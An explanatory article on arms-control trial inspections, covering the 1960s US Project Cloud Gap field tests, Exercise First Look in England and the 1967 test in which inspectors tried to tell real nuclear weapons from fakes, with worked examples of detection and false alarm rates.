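# Trial inspections and red-team field exercises against simulated treaty cheaters

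## What a trial inspection is and what it measures

In the summer of 1967, American military inspectors at a weapons plant in Texas examined 72 bombs and warheads and had to say which were real nuclear weapons and which were fakes. Forty were real, and the organisers had included 32 fakes to test whether the inspectors would notice them. The official account is *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the US government body then responsible for arms control.

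A trial inspection is a rehearsal of a treaty inspection, held at a real or mocked-up site to learn whether the procedure works. States that limit their weapons by treaty usually want to check on one another, and for many kinds of weapon that means letting foreign inspectors into bases, factories and laboratories. Since the 1960s, governments have used trial inspections to try to find out, before a treaty depended on it, whether inspectors would catch a cheat and how much an honest state would have to reveal to them. The same two questions now arise for agreements that would limit AI development.

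### Why paper studies were not enough

The first serious work on cheating was done at a desk. In *Inspection for Disarmament*, an American study, Melman (1958) set up three "Evasion Teams" and asked each to plan how a country might beat the inspection system the book proposed. The teams worked independently and included no soldiers or officials. They judged that producing complicated weapons in secret would be very hard. One team thought a cheating country would do better to hide weapons while disarmament was getting under way, and Melman agreed.

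A plan on paper can usefully suggest where inspectors should look. But nobody has to hide or find anything, so it cannot show how often a tired inspector on a factory floor would miss important evidence.

The US government's Inspection Study Group came to a similar view in 1962. William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the panel, which had members from the Pentagon, the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the White House science office. They believed that existing technology could support an inspection system, but thought that nobody knew nearly enough about what it could do in use. Equipment and methods had to go "off the shelf, into the field", singly and in combination, under conditions as close as possible to a real inspection, because studying a sensor's physical properties would not answer that question.

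The group wanted tests partly because it feared missing a cheat, but it also suspected that some of its proposed methods duplicated one another and that many were more thorough than a real treaty would need. Inspectors cost money, and the other side must agree to every right of access, so a planner wants the least inspection that still does the job. The group saw no way to find that minimum except by testing. It wanted the tests done early so that negotiators could use the results to decide which rights of access they needed.

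According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history of its work under President Johnson, early studies done without such evidence assumed that inspectors on the ground would have to supply all the assurance alone. The studies called for access so intrusive that its political acceptability came into doubt. By then the group's advice had already led to Project Cloud Gap, a joint field-testing programme of the agency and the Pentagon.

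### Who takes part

The host is the party whose site the inspectors visit, or the team that plays that party. The organisers may also appoint an evasion team, or red team, to hide, substitute or falsify something. A neutral control team runs the exercise and knows what the evasion team hid. It scores the inspectors' findings against the ground truth, which is its record of what was really present.

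These jobs can overlap, sometimes awkwardly. In the 1967 test, the control staff kept the true record, coordinated the evasion that plant employees carried out, and escorted the inspectors. An escort who knows the answer can unintentionally reveal it by hurrying past one object or hovering near another.

A real inspection has no ground truth to check its findings against. When inspectors find nothing, either the host was honest or they missed something, and their report will look much the same in both cases. Rich Hooper, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, noted in *Disarmament Forum* (1999), a journal of the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), that in twenty-five years of comprehensive inspections the IAEA had never detected a diversion of the nuclear material under its watch. For part of that time, Iraq was running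 a secret production effort outside the places inspectors could access. Even such a long clean record is little evidence of how good the inspectors are unless somebody also knows how much there was to find. Planting violations in a trial inspection is one way to know this.

### Scoring the inspectors

Two rates measure how well inspectors do. The detection rate is the share of planted violations they correctly report. The false alarm rate is the share of honest items or sites they report as violations.

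Suppose the control team sets out 100 sealed containers, of which 20 are fakes. The inspectors call 23 containers fake, and they are right about 15 and wrong about eight. The detection rate is 15 out of 20 fakes, or 75 per cent, and the false alarm rate is 8 out of 80 genuine containers, or 10 per cent.

Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone. Inspectors who call everything fake have a perfect detection rate but accuse every honest host. The percentage of correct calls can also mislead. If 20 of 100 containers are fake, a team that declares them all genuine is right 80 times and catches nobody. Inspectors who toss a coin will average 50 per cent on both rates, so a good result is a detection rate far above the false alarm rate.

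The share of fakes among the items inspected also affects how often an accusation is right. In the example, 15 of 23 accusations were right, about two in three. If the same inspectors, with the same skill, checked 1,000 containers under a treaty that almost everyone obeys, and only two were fakes, they would on average catch one or two of the fakes and wrongly accuse the hosts of about 100 honest containers. Only about one accusation in 68 would be right. An exercise with many fakes can therefore make an inspector's accusation look much more trustworthy than it would be in a real inspection, where a false accusation between rival governments is a serious mistake.

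Luck can also strongly affect the results of small exercises. If inspectors catch 15 of 20 fakes, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 50 to about 90 per cent, and that range assumes that each fake was a separate test of their skill. If the evasion team built all 20 in the same way, the control team has learned only how well the inspectors detect that one method.

A low detection rate can still deter a cheat who must commit several violations, provided the chances of detecting each one are independent. If inspectors detect 30 per cent of violations, a cheat has only a 17 per cent chance of getting five past them (0.7 multiplied by itself five times). But if all five rely on one disguise that the inspectors cannot see through, adding more violations hardly raises the risk of being caught.

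All of this assumes that the inspectors are at the right site. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, warned in the same issue of the UNIDIR journal that an inspection can confirm only that nothing irregular appears to be happening at a particular place and time. If inspectors have a one-in-five chance of visiting the site of a violation, and a 75 per cent chance of detecting it once there, their overall chance of detecting it is 15 per cent.

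Some treaties try to improve those odds with the challenge inspection, an inspection at short notice of a site that another party suspects. Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, the site may be any facility on a member's territory, declared or not, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* entitles the host to learn the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country, and the host may then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the perimeter. Even with the minimum warning, the host can therefore have five days to prepare. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, however, it must start recording vehicles that leave the site. A trial inspection can measure how much a guilty plant could clean up under these conditions.

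### Access and its price

The simplest way to raise the detection rate is to let inspectors see more. The parties fix in advance how much inspectors may see, touch and measure, which negotiators call the access level. A higher access level also means more disclosure, which is the secret or commercially sensitive information that the host reveals during an inspection. Even an honest host has secrets, and some of them, such as the design of a warhead or the recipe for a drug, are right beside the evidence that would clear it. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote in its report on the 1967 test that any way of showing that weapons are being destroyed has to convince the inspectors, protect sensitive design information and be practicable.

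A good trial repeats the same inspection at several access levels and records both the detection rate and the secrets disclosed. For example, opening one panel on each object might raise the detection rate from 40 to 60 per cent and expose two secrets. A host might well accept that. If an X-ray then added only five percentage points and exposed twenty more secrets, the host probably wouldn't accept it. Secrets are harder to count than fakes, partly because some are worth far more than others. Inspectors also may not realise what they have seen, so someone who knows the full list of secrets has to watch the inspection.

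Treaties use managed access to let inspectors in while protecting secrets, through measures such as shrouding, escorts and fixed routes. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected violation, for instance by lifting part of a shroud. It is hard to judge from the treaty text whether this would satisfy a suspicious inspector.

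Even a brief look at some objects would reveal too much to inspectors. An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object and shows inspectors only a yes or no. It greatly reduces what they learn, but they have to trust the device, and a dishonest host might have tampered with it. A trial that uses one therefore needs an evasion team that tries to tamper with the device as well as the object.

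Chain of custody is the set of seals, tags, cameras and records that inspectors use to show that nobody swapped an item between two checks. Without it, even if inspectors measured an item perfectly on Monday, they could not know whether the same item was in the container on Friday.

### Four designs

People use the phrase "we tested the inspection" for several quite different activities, and the differences decide what anyone may conclude.

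The invented example above is a blinded test with planted violations. The inspectors do not know which items or sites are violations, and preferably do not know how many there are. Such a test can measure how often inspectors with a given amount of training and access notice a given set of tricks. The detection rate applies only to those tricks. Almost any inspectors will score well against an unimaginative evasion team, so a high score means little without knowing how hard the evasion team tried.

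Rehearsals at cooperative sites are much more common in some fields. A state inspects one of its own factories, or invites others to, and nobody cheats. The organisers learn how long the visit takes, whether the instruments work in a real plant, which safety rules get in the way and what confidential information the visit reveals. A rehearsal cannot produce a detection rate, because there is nothing to detect. In principle it could produce a false alarm rate, since every accusation would be wrong, but inspectors who know that their host is honest have little reason to accuse anyone. When a government reports that its rehearsal went well, it has shown that the procedure is practicable, but not whether it would catch a cheat.

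In a role-play between governments, officials and scientists from two or more countries act as the host and the inspecting state, and negotiate access as they go. The exercise tests the relationship between the two sides by showing whether they can agree on a procedure acceptable to both despite their opposed interests, and where they get stuck. For example, the host's security officer might refuse to admit a particular instrument, a problem that a laboratory test would not reveal. Such exercises often end with the inspectors stating how confident they feel. Their opinion is worth recording, but it can be checked only if the control team kept a ground truth that the inspectors did not know.

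In a covert test of a working inspection system, someone tries to slip a violation past inspectors who are on ordinary duty and don't know they are being tested, much as an airport authority might send a staff member through a checkpoint with a dummy weapon. This design can show what inspectors catch in a normal week. A blinded test cannot quite do that, because people who know they are in an exercise tend to look harder. Covert tests are awkward under a treaty between states, because the tester has to stage an apparent breach and any alarm will reach real diplomats. At least a few senior people on both sides would have to know beforehand, and any of them could leak the plan. A government can much more easily test its own customs officers or licensing offices this way.

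## American field tests on bases, airfields and missile plants, 1963–1968

Project Cloud Gap was the American government's main attempt in the 1960s to test how well arms inspectors would do on a real base or in a real factory. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) ran it jointly with the Pentagon until September 1967, then continued the testing itself. By 1968, seven field tests were finished and two more were under way. One of the nine was the 1967 test with real and fake nuclear weapons. The others dealt with tanks, troops, aircraft, missile factories, signs of underground explosions and a piece of monitoring equipment.

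### How Cloud Gap worked

The law that created ACDA required its director to use existing facilities as far as possible, and the Pentagon was an obvious partner. It had the manpower and experience, and its forces were the "logical targets" of arms control inspection, as ACDA wrote in its history of the programme. The Pentagon and ACDA jointly chaired a steering committee through which other interested parts of the government also guided the tests.

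Inspectors could not have counted tanks on an army base without the army's help, but the arrangement also gave the Pentagon a say in how closely they inspected its bases. The Pentagon could have used that influence to keep awkward questions out of the trials, though nothing in ACDA's account suggests that it did.

ACDA dated the project to 1962, while *Project CLOUD GAP*, a web page of the Federation of American Scientists, dates it to 1963. The difference probably comes from the slow start. The staff spent the second half of 1962 organising and recruiting, and the first inspectors went into the field in October 1963. ACDA acknowledged that the early choice of tests depended largely on practical matters: the staff was small and needed experience, the budget was very modest, and it was unclear how the project would get its resources.

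The table lists the eight tests in order of fieldwork date, as far as ACDA gave the dates. "None mentioned" means that ACDA's history describes no evasion. The history is a summary, so it may omit some cheating.

| Test | Place | Dates | Deliberate cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-3: armoured vehicles | Fort Hood, Texas | October 1963 to March 1964 | None mentioned |
| CG-12: a large troop movement | Not stated | April to May 1964 | None; the forces moved openly |
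| CG-9A: missile production | Four American missile plants | September 1964 to March 1965 | Yes |
| FT-4: ground forces | Five US Army installations | May to June 1966 | None mentioned |
| CG-13: air forces | Four air bases and 12 other airfields | Not stated; reports dated 1967 | None mentioned |
| FT-1A: signs of underground nuclear tests | Arizona and Nevada | January to May 1967 | None mentioned |
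| FT-15: Exercise First Look | Southern England | 1968 | Expected beforehand, unconfirmed |
| FT-45: a data link | Not stated | Under way in 1968 | Planned attack on the equipment |

### Counting tanks, troops and aircraft

Four of the tests imagined a treaty that limited ordinary ground and air forces, and asked how well inspectors could count them.

CG-3 tested resident inspection, in which inspectors stay at a site instead of visiting now and then. For five months, teams of four moved fairly freely around Fort Hood while they made an inventory of its armoured vehicles. An additional phase, CG-3A, gave a first idea of whether aerial photographs could help. ACDA regarded the whole exercise largely as practice in running such tests. Its most tangible product was a manual with detailed procedures for setting up and operating a resident inspection system.

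CG-12 tested whether inspectors could follow moving forces. American forces were shifting men and supplies ahead of a major exercise, and the inspectors tried to monitor and report the movement from seven ground posts and 41 reconnaissance flights, with a little help from light aircraft and helicopters. ACDA stationed teams in cities that were transport hubs, at airfields and along an arbitrary line that stood in for a border. The weather and terrain were close to ideal, and nobody tried to hide anything. Failure under such easy conditions would have counted heavily against the inspectors, but success would be little evidence that they could spot a division moving at night in small groups.

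Keeping inspectors permanently on every base is expensive and irritates the host, so FT-4 tested occasional inspections by ground, air and combined teams. ACDA first held trials at one installation, where inspectors covered barracks and a major training area. It then sent inspectors to several other installations, under conditions closer to those of a real intermittent inspection.

CG-13 was a similar test for air forces, which are harder to track because a squadron can fly to another runway in an hour. It covered four bases of the Tactical Air Command, which flew the US Air Force's fighters and other tactical aircraft, and twelve other airfields that could support such planes. In five experiments, ACDA tried resident teams, teams that occasionally visited undeclared sites, observers in aircraft, aerial photography and unattended sensors. Searching undeclared airfields could reveal hidden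 planes, but ACDA did not say whether the organisers had hidden any.

Even without any cheating, tests like these can measure how accurately inspectors count. Suppose a treaty allows 1,000 tanks, and trials at honest bases show that inspectors' totals scatter around the true number in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 tanks. A count of 1,010 would not prove a violation. If the inspectors' government protests only at counts above 1,060, it will wrongly accuse a country with exactly 1,000 tanks about 2 per cent of the time. But a country with 1,060 tanks will escape accusation in half of all inspections, even if it hides none of them. Counting error therefore limits how small a violation inspectors can reliably detect. A country that hides tanks can exceed the limit by more, and trials at honest bases cannot measure how much more.

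ACDA wrote that its four tests of this kind produced the first quantitative, rather than subjective, measurements of inspection techniques and the variables that affect them, but it left the numbers out of its history. It classified most volumes of the final reports as Confidential and marked two others for official use only. No declassified copies have turned up, so the counting errors remain unknown to the public.

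### Evasion at the missile plants

CG-9A was a much tougher test. American diplomats at the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, then the main disarmament forum, had suggested freezing the number and characteristics of missiles and other vehicles that deliver or intercept nuclear weapons. A freeze on numbers would require a way to know what factories were producing. For six months, inspectors at four major American missile plants tried to verify production and shipments by observation while other people tried to deceive them.

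ACDA wanted to learn how much access inspectors needed and how often they needed it. In the most restricted arrangement, they stayed at the plant's perimeter. In another, they could also watch the area outside the shipping and receiving buildings. Separate teams inspected production. Inspections ranged from continuous to monthly. Shipment teams had six to 14 members and production teams had one to seven, and ACDA reported evasion against both.

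The different access levels were probably the most useful feature of the design. An inspector at the gate learns almost nothing about how a company builds missiles, so a host would much rather allow that than a walk along the assembly line. But a guidance unit in an ordinary crate is much easier to disguise than a complete missile, and the test covered subassemblies as well as whole missiles. Negotiators could have asked for less access if the perimeter teams had caught nearly as many violations as the production teams, but would have known that a perimeter deal was of little use if the perimeter teams had missed most of the crates.

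Cheats' opportunities also depend on how often inspectors visit. If illegal work is visible for one week in a month, a one-day visit on a random date has roughly a one-in-four chance of coinciding with it. Resident inspectors are there all week, though they may not recognise what they see. By testing both schedules, the organisers could in principle distinguish between violations that inspectors missed because they were away and those they overlooked while present.

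The test also examined how useful a plant's own declarations were to inspectors. A declaration gives inspectors a specific claim to check. If a factory reports ten missiles a month and the shipment team sees eleven leave, the inspectors have a discrepancy to pursue, even if they never find out where the extra missile came from. But a false declaration that matches everything the inspectors can see may reassure them.

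ACDA's history contains no detection rate or false alarm rate for CG-9A, and no account of what the evaders did, how many violations they attempted or whether the inspectors had been told to expect any. The final report, in three volumes dated June and August 1966, was classified Confidential, and no declassified copy has turned up. The loss matters because this was the only one of the eight tests for which ACDA's history records that cheating actually took place.

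The missile-plant test took six months, and more than another year passed before its final report was complete. By 1968, American officials had become less interested in the treaty that CG-9A was meant to support. According to ACDA, their attention had moved from freezing the production or quantity of missiles to limiting their characteristics and types, which inspectors would check at flight tests and launches.

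### Looking for underground explosions

In FT-1A, inspectors looked for evidence of a secret underground nuclear test. A comprehensive test ban would need some way to settle suspicions, because seismometers that detect a tremor can't always show what caused it. The inspectors searched for visible traces from the ground and the air, and sampled the atmosphere and soil gas for radioactive material. They worked near Fort Huachuca, Arizona, and near Mercury, Nevada.

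Mercury served the government's nuclear test site, where the United States had set off many underground explosions. Fort Huachuca had no such history. Sending inspectors to both places without telling them which was which could have measured false alarms as well as detections, but ACDA did not say that it ran the test blind, and it mentioned no attempt to disguise a test site. ACDA wrote only that the work "provided information" about how effective the methods were. Its preliminary report of September 1967 was also Confidential, and the results have not come to light. Later exercises, which return to the problem with staged nuclear tests, are better documented.

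### The end of the joint project

According to ACDA, Cloud Gap ended because Congress, when it acted on the defence appropriations bill for fiscal year 1968, required the Pentagon to end its part in the project. The joint venture formally ceased on 13 September 1967, seven weeks after the two agencies had signed a new working agreement. In popular accounts, the government instead abandoned the project after a helicopter crash killed several team members during a mock inspection.

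ACDA's version deserves more weight because it comes from the body that ran the programme, gives an exact date and describes the effect on the budget. A crash cannot have ended the testing, because the testing continued. The crash may well have happened, though, since several of the tests used aircraft and an official history might leave it out. It could also have played some part in Congress's action, which ACDA did not explain.

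Cloud Gap became the Field Operations Division of ACDA's Weapons Evaluation and Control Bureau. The Pentagon could still lend people and bases, but ACDA now had to reimburse the Pentagon for the full cost, including soldiers' pay. A new advisory committee with members from ACDA, the State Department, the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon took over coordination.

### Exercise First Look

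The most ambitious of the forces tests, and the first outside the United States, took place in England the following year. Lord Chalfont, a Foreign Office minister, had announced it to the House of Lords in April 1967, according to Hansard (1967), Parliament's official record. Britain had followed the American programme through a liaison officer since 1965. In the new test, British forces stationed in the area would play the host country's forces under an imaginary treaty limiting conventional land and air forces, and the inspection teams would play an international inspectorate.

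Chalfont expected the host to try to deceive the inspectors. When asked whether the exercise would include nuclear weapons, he said he did not yet know whether the British side would smuggle some in as part of its deception. Viscount St Davids worried about how it would look if one side was hiding weapons while the other was revealing them. Chalfont replied that this was the whole point. The government wanted to show sceptics that cheating was extremely difficult, and it could test this only by having one side try to cheat and the other catch it.

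It was a good argument for an evasion team, but the stated purpose was slightly worrying, because a government that wants to show that cheating is difficult has a reason not to cheat too cleverly. It is also unclear whether the British troops cheated at all. No known account from 1968 or later confirms that they did, and ACDA did not mention evasion in describing First Look, although it did in describing the missile-plant and bomb tests.

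Horeb (1968), in *Eagle eyes look for illegal arms*, a report for the American forces' newspaper *Stars and Stripes*, described an exercise in which two-person crews kept track of 30,000 British troops across 2,000 square miles. Each crew had an American inspector and a British driver, and the inspectors' equipment included cameras, binoculars, tape recorders and infrared detectors. Analysts then studied what the crews brought back. Local drivers were no doubt convenient on English roads, but in a real inspection a driver from the host country might choose a route that suited the host or warn the next unit.

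Earlier tests had mostly measured individual inspection techniques. First Look compared "subsystems", ACDA's term for combinations of techniques such as observers inside and outside military sites, reconnaissance aircraft and unattended sensors. Each subsystem independently inspected the entire area. This was much closer to the choice negotiators face between whole packages of inspection rights. If a few cars and some sensors found as much as a package with aircraft, negotiators would not need to bargain for the flights. The comparison would be fair only if the troops were about equally hard to find each time, and ACDA did not explain how it ensured this.

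Seven weeks into the testing, an exercise representative was already telling reporters the main conclusion, that a treaty could be policed without large numbers of people or a lot of obtrusive equipment. Horeb noted that more detailed conclusions would have to wait. The claim is partly plausible, since small crews evidently worked across a large area without much fuss. But a small inspectorate is an advantage only if it notices enough, and the representative didn't say how many of the 30,000 troops the crews had found, or how many violations, if there were any.

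The organisers also wanted outsiders to see the exercise. Brigadier Paul Ward, the British officer in charge, kept it open to the press, and military and political representatives of 12 NATO countries spent three days with the test teams in August. ACDA later called the exercise a "very credible demonstration" for its official visitors. Such a demonstration can make inspection look less alarming to governments, which has some diplomatic value, but visitors watching a team work cannot tell what it has missed.

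The organisers most needed to persuade visitors from the Soviet bloc, but the sources conflict on whether any came. Horeb reported that Czechoslovakia had formally accepted an invitation for 14 and 15 August, the only one of the Geneva committee's five Eastern members to do so. But according to NATO's *List of Issues for Possible Negotiation with the East* (1969), the committee's Warsaw Pact members declined to send observers. Both could be true if Czechoslovakia withdrew at the last minute. It was then in the middle of the Prague Spring, and Soviet-led forces invaded less than a week after the planned visit.

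British ministers were more cautious than the representative at the exercise. In October 1968 Fred Mulley, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that analysts were still working on the information and that it was too soon to draw conclusions (Hansard, 1968). He said the exercise ran from June to September, while NATO gave March to October, which perhaps includes preparation and packing up. In November another member asked him to publish the findings as a White Paper, and he replied that the government would wish to make the results widely known but had not yet considered how (Hansard, 1968).

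An archive catalogue at King's College London lists ACDA's final report, *report on field test 15 'Exercise First Look'*, dated January 1969, but no copy of the text has turned up online. It is probably the first source to consult on whether small crews can keep count of an army. Months after the report's date, a NATO working group was still deciding what conclusions to draw from the exercise.

NATO officials were meanwhile considering a second exercise of the same type, to which they would again invite Eastern observers. If it went well, they thought, the two sides might study inspection methods together and eventually hold a joint field test. They hoped to convince the Soviet Union that it could accept inspection without giving away military intelligence. They also thought a refusal would be useful, because the Eastern governments would have to answer to public opinion for it. The Soviet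 Union might reasonably have seen such an invitation as partly a publicity move.

### A simulation and an attack on a machine

Field tests on this scale are expensive, and ACDA could no longer count on getting soldiers for free, so it began work on a computer model called VISTA (Visual Inspection Simulation Techniques for Analysis). The staff planned to compare the model's results statistically with those of the forces tests, then use it to try inspection procedures in other environments and with a wider range of variables.

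Modeling is a sensible way to learn more from a few costly experiments. If ACDA had tested teams of two and six, for instance, a model that reproduced both results could reasonably estimate how a team of four would do. It would be much less reliable for a new kind of deception. A model fitted to troops who were not hiding contains no information about how well they could hide, so its results on that question would only reflect its programmers' assumptions. ACDA had not yet reported how closely the model matched the field data.

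In FT-45, people tried to defeat equipment designed for unattended monitoring. ACDA expected unattended sensors to make inspection less obtrusive, and hoped to use them to monitor how declared nuclear facilities were operating under international safeguards. But the host would control the building that held the sensor, and the readings would have to be sent to the inspectors. A dishonest host might leave the sensor alone and interfere with the signal, for example by recording a normal day's readings and playing them back while something else went on. ACDA had designed a complete tamper-resistant system and had built the part that carried the data.

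The test had two phases. In the first, which was under way in 1968, specialists would study the data link for weaknesses. In the second, they would try to exploit them while the link operated in a simulated nuclear environment. Computer security firms now test clients' networks in much the same way. A successful attack would show the designers a specific fault to repair, but failure would not prove the link secure, because a government with more time and money than ACDA's team might still succeed. The test plan, dated May 1968, was unclassified, but no report of the results has turned up.

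## The 1967 test with real and fake nuclear weapons

Most of the Cloud Gap results are still missing, but the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's final report on the nuclear weapons test, Field Test FT-34, is largely public. It records how many fakes the inspectors caught at four levels of access and how many secrets they saw. The scores need careful interpretation because the organisers' design of the fakes determined part of the result.

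### The offer behind the test

In September 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, offered to transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium-235 to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union would transfer 40,000. Both countries would obtain the material by destroying nuclear weapons. The United States had been making similar offers since 1960, and the Soviet Union had rejected them, objecting among other things that handing over uranium was "not disarmament", presumably because a country could take it from its stocks without giving up any weapons. According to ACDA, Goldberg proposed the public destruction of weapons to meet that objection.

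A country could cheat on such a deal in two ways. It could hand in fake weapons, supply the promised uranium from elsewhere, and keep its real arsenal. Or it could destroy real weapons and hand over less uranium than it claimed.

Under the inspection plan, inspectors would judge what had happened inside the dismantling plant from what went in and what came out, without ever seeing inside an open weapon. They would first look at the weapons in a fenced compound and perhaps weigh them. They would then tour the empty plant to check that nobody had left nuclear material there, and wait outside the fence while the host's staff took the weapons apart. Afterwards they would watch the explosives burn, follow the scrap to its disposal, measure the uranium and plutonium, and tour the plant again to check that nothing had stayed behind.

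### Staging the inspection

ACDA used four plants of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which made the country's nuclear weapons, because no single American plant did all of this work. Workers at Pantex, in Texas, took the weapons apart and burned the explosives. Rocky Flats, in Colorado, handled the plutonium, and the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, handled the uranium. Most of the remaining parts went to Paducah, Kentucky, for smelting, burial or storage. The fieldwork lasted from 21 June to 20 October 1967. The whole test took 43 person-years, including 11 for planning. The Pentagon supplied 23 of the 43.

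The 40 real weapons and 32 fakes came in four identical batches, each with ten real weapons and eight fakes. The real weapons were of five types, all due for retirement, and the fakes were of four types.

All but one of the 26 military inspectors were serving officers. They had some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry and received ten days of training. ACDA divided them into two groups, each with a chief inspector, two teams of two and two teams of four. Each group inspected two batches. The teams examined the objects at one of four access levels:

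- **A1:** the outside only, including size, weight and centre of gravity, with tape over the markings and access doors.
- **A2:** also a look through opened access doors, and Geiger counter readings at the surface.
- **A3:** also photographs, and instruments that could detect plutonium and identify radioactive materials.
- **A4:** also X-ray plates.

Access also varied in the other stages. At the burning ground, for instance, some teams saw only closed boxes go into the fire, while others could open the boxes first.

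Inspectors had to call an object real unless they could give evidence that it was fake. A treaty would probably need the same rule, since a government can't accuse a rival of cheating on one officer's hunch. The rule also tends to raise inspectors' scores on real weapons and lower their scores on fakes.

The organisers had some trouble keeping details of the test from the inspectors. They trained inspectors and control staff together in some sessions, and the control staff kept asking about the make-up of the batches and the planned cheating, which nobody could discuss in front of the inspectors. ACDA later recommended training the two groups separately.

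### How often the inspectors were right

The inspectors identified almost none of the fakes from the outside. They did much better when they could look through a door and use a Geiger counter, and somewhat better still with more equipment.

| Access level | Fakes correctly called fake | Rate the designers expected for fakes | Real weapons correctly called real | All correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
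| A1 | 3% | 0% | 85% | 48% |
| A2 | 40% | 25% | 90% | 68% |
| A3 | 53% | 50% | 92% | 75% |
| A4 | 62% | 75% | 95% | 80% |

The percentages are consistent with 32 judgments of fakes and 40 of real weapons at each access level. In that case, the inspectors would have caught one fake at A1, 13 at A2, 17 at A3 and 20 at A4, and mistaken six real weapons for fakes at A1, four at A2, three at A3 and two at A4. This count gives 288 judgments in total, but ACDA reported 720, of which 478 were correct. ACDA's total may be higher because inspectors also judged dismantled parts at Paducah.

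At A1, inspectors made seven accusations that a weapon was fake, and one was correct. A real weapon was more likely than a fake one to be called fake. ACDA blamed guesswork, and noted that inspectors sometimes gave questionable reasons for calling a weapon fake, especially when it was real. A team that called every object real without inspecting any would have been right about 40 of 72, or 56 per cent, while the A1 teams were right 48 per cent of the time.

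The increase from one fake to 13 is far too large to be due to chance. Chance could explain either of the later increases, from 13 to 17 and from 17 to 20. ACDA's own statistical analysis found a significant difference between A1 and A2 but little between A3 and A4.

Practice may also have helped. The batches were identical, and inspectors worked faster the second time. The first group averaged 26 minutes per object on its first batch and 16 on its second. ACDA observed that teams picked up more secrets when they moved to a higher access level after working at a lower one. If they also became better at recognising fakes, some of the apparent benefit of greater access came from experience.

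According to ACDA, team size mattered little. Teams of four caught 45 per cent of fakes overall and teams of two caught 34 per cent. The gap was wide at A3, where the larger teams caught 75 per cent and the smaller ones 31, but it disappeared at A4. Each of the A3 figures seems to be based on only 16 calls, so one unusually good team could have produced the gap.

No team got a whole batch right. Scores ranged from seven to 17 correct calls out of 18. But inspectors under a treaty don't need to find every fake, because one proven fake would be enough to start a crisis. At A2, a team on average caught about three of the eight fakes in a batch and mistook one real weapon for a fake. A host that cheated in exactly this way, on this scale, could not reasonably have expected to get away with it.

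### What a call of "real" was worth

The proposed inspection was meant to provide reassurance, so the most important judgment was that an object was real. The value of that judgment depends on how many of the objects judged real were fake.

At A1, the calculation goes like this:

1. Inspectors called 85 per cent of the 40 real weapons real, which is 34.
2. They caught 3 per cent of the 32 fakes and passed the other 97 per cent, which is 31.
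3. They therefore called 65 objects real, of which 34 were.
4. 34 divided by 65 is about 52 per cent.

At A4, the inspectors called 38 of the real weapons (95 per cent) and 12 of the fakes (38 per cent) real. So 76 per cent of the objects they called real, or 38 of 50, were real.

An object picked at random had a 56 per cent chance of being real. When an A1 inspector judged an object real, the chance was slightly lower. Judgments made with X-rays were more reliable, but one in four of the objects that passed was fake.

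By contrast, inspectors at A4 were right about 20 of the 22 objects they called fake, or 91 per cent. The rule about evidence explains much of this difference, because it made inspectors pass anything doubtful. If ACDA had told them to accuse whenever they were unsure, they would have caught more fakes but also falsely accused more honest hosts. All these percentages also depend on the share of fake weapons in the batch, which was 44 per cent, and would change greatly under a treaty where cheating was rare.

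### How the fakes shaped the scores

ACDA made the four types of fake progressively harder to catch. It expected inspectors to detect one type at A2, another at A3 and a third at A4, and the fourth to pass at every level tested. With equal numbers of each type, if the plan had worked perfectly, the detection rates would have been 0, 25, 50 and 75 per cent, the rates the designers predicted.

The designers partly set the result by choosing which types to include. With the same inspectors and X-ray plates, the expected rate would have been 100 per cent from A2 upwards if they had used only the easiest type, and zero throughout if they had used only the hardest. The 62 per cent at A4 is therefore very weak evidence of how well X-rays would do against a real adversary, who would have no reason to build the three easier types.

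The results that departed from the plan are more informative about the inspectors. At A2, they caught 13 fakes when the designers expected eight, so at least five were fakes they weren't supposed to recognise yet. Some may have been lucky guesses, since the same teams also called one real weapon in ten a fake. At A4, they caught 20 when the designers expected 24, so some inspectors evidently missed fakes even with the evidence in front of them. ACDA noted that the X-ray images of many components overlapped confusingly, and that heavy shielding hid what lay behind it.

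ACDA's summary volume doesn't break the scores down by type of fake. The most useful number for a negotiator would be how often inspectors caught the fourth type, since that would be the test's closest measure of how they perform against a serious cheat.

After the fieldwork, ACDA ran a paper exercise. Five teams of three specialists from AEC laboratories received a booklet describing the nine types of object, with the information available at each access level. Each team judged the objects twice, once using only the field data and once also using its own knowledge. Averaged over both sets of judgements, the specialists identified 8 per cent of fakes at A1, 23 per cent at A2 and A3, and 58 per cent at A4. They almost never called a real weapon fake. They caught fewer fakes than the officers, most of whom knew far less about weapons, perhaps because the specialists were stricter about what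 counted as evidence.

The booklet also covered a fifth level, A5, which nobody had tried in the field. Inspectors would have complete access while the host took the weapons apart, and could measure and sample the nuclear parts. The specialists' calls at A5 were all correct, but this is weaker evidence than the field scores because they were reading about four designs of fake, with no host trying to mislead them in person. Some were still only 99 per cent convinced that the real weapons would explode with full force, because a tiny flaw in some dimensions could spoil a design without being visible.

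The AEC's staff were more pessimistic. Allan Labowitz, its special assistant for disarmament, told the commissioners in a November 1967 memo that the only way to be sure a weapon was real was to set it off, which the staff did not regard as "an acceptable or sensible technique". Strictly speaking he was right, but a treaty partner might accept much less than certainty. The Federation of American Scientists later put the memo online.

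### Cheating in the laboratory

Even when the weapons were real, the inspectors had to know how much uranium came out of them. The host's laboratories measured this, and the host could tamper with them. Staff at Oak Ridge made uranium samples appear to contain about 2 per cent more uranium-235 than they did. On a transfer of 60,000 kilograms, a 2 per cent overstatement would let a country keep roughly 1,200 kilograms that it had promised to give up, enough for dozens of bombs.

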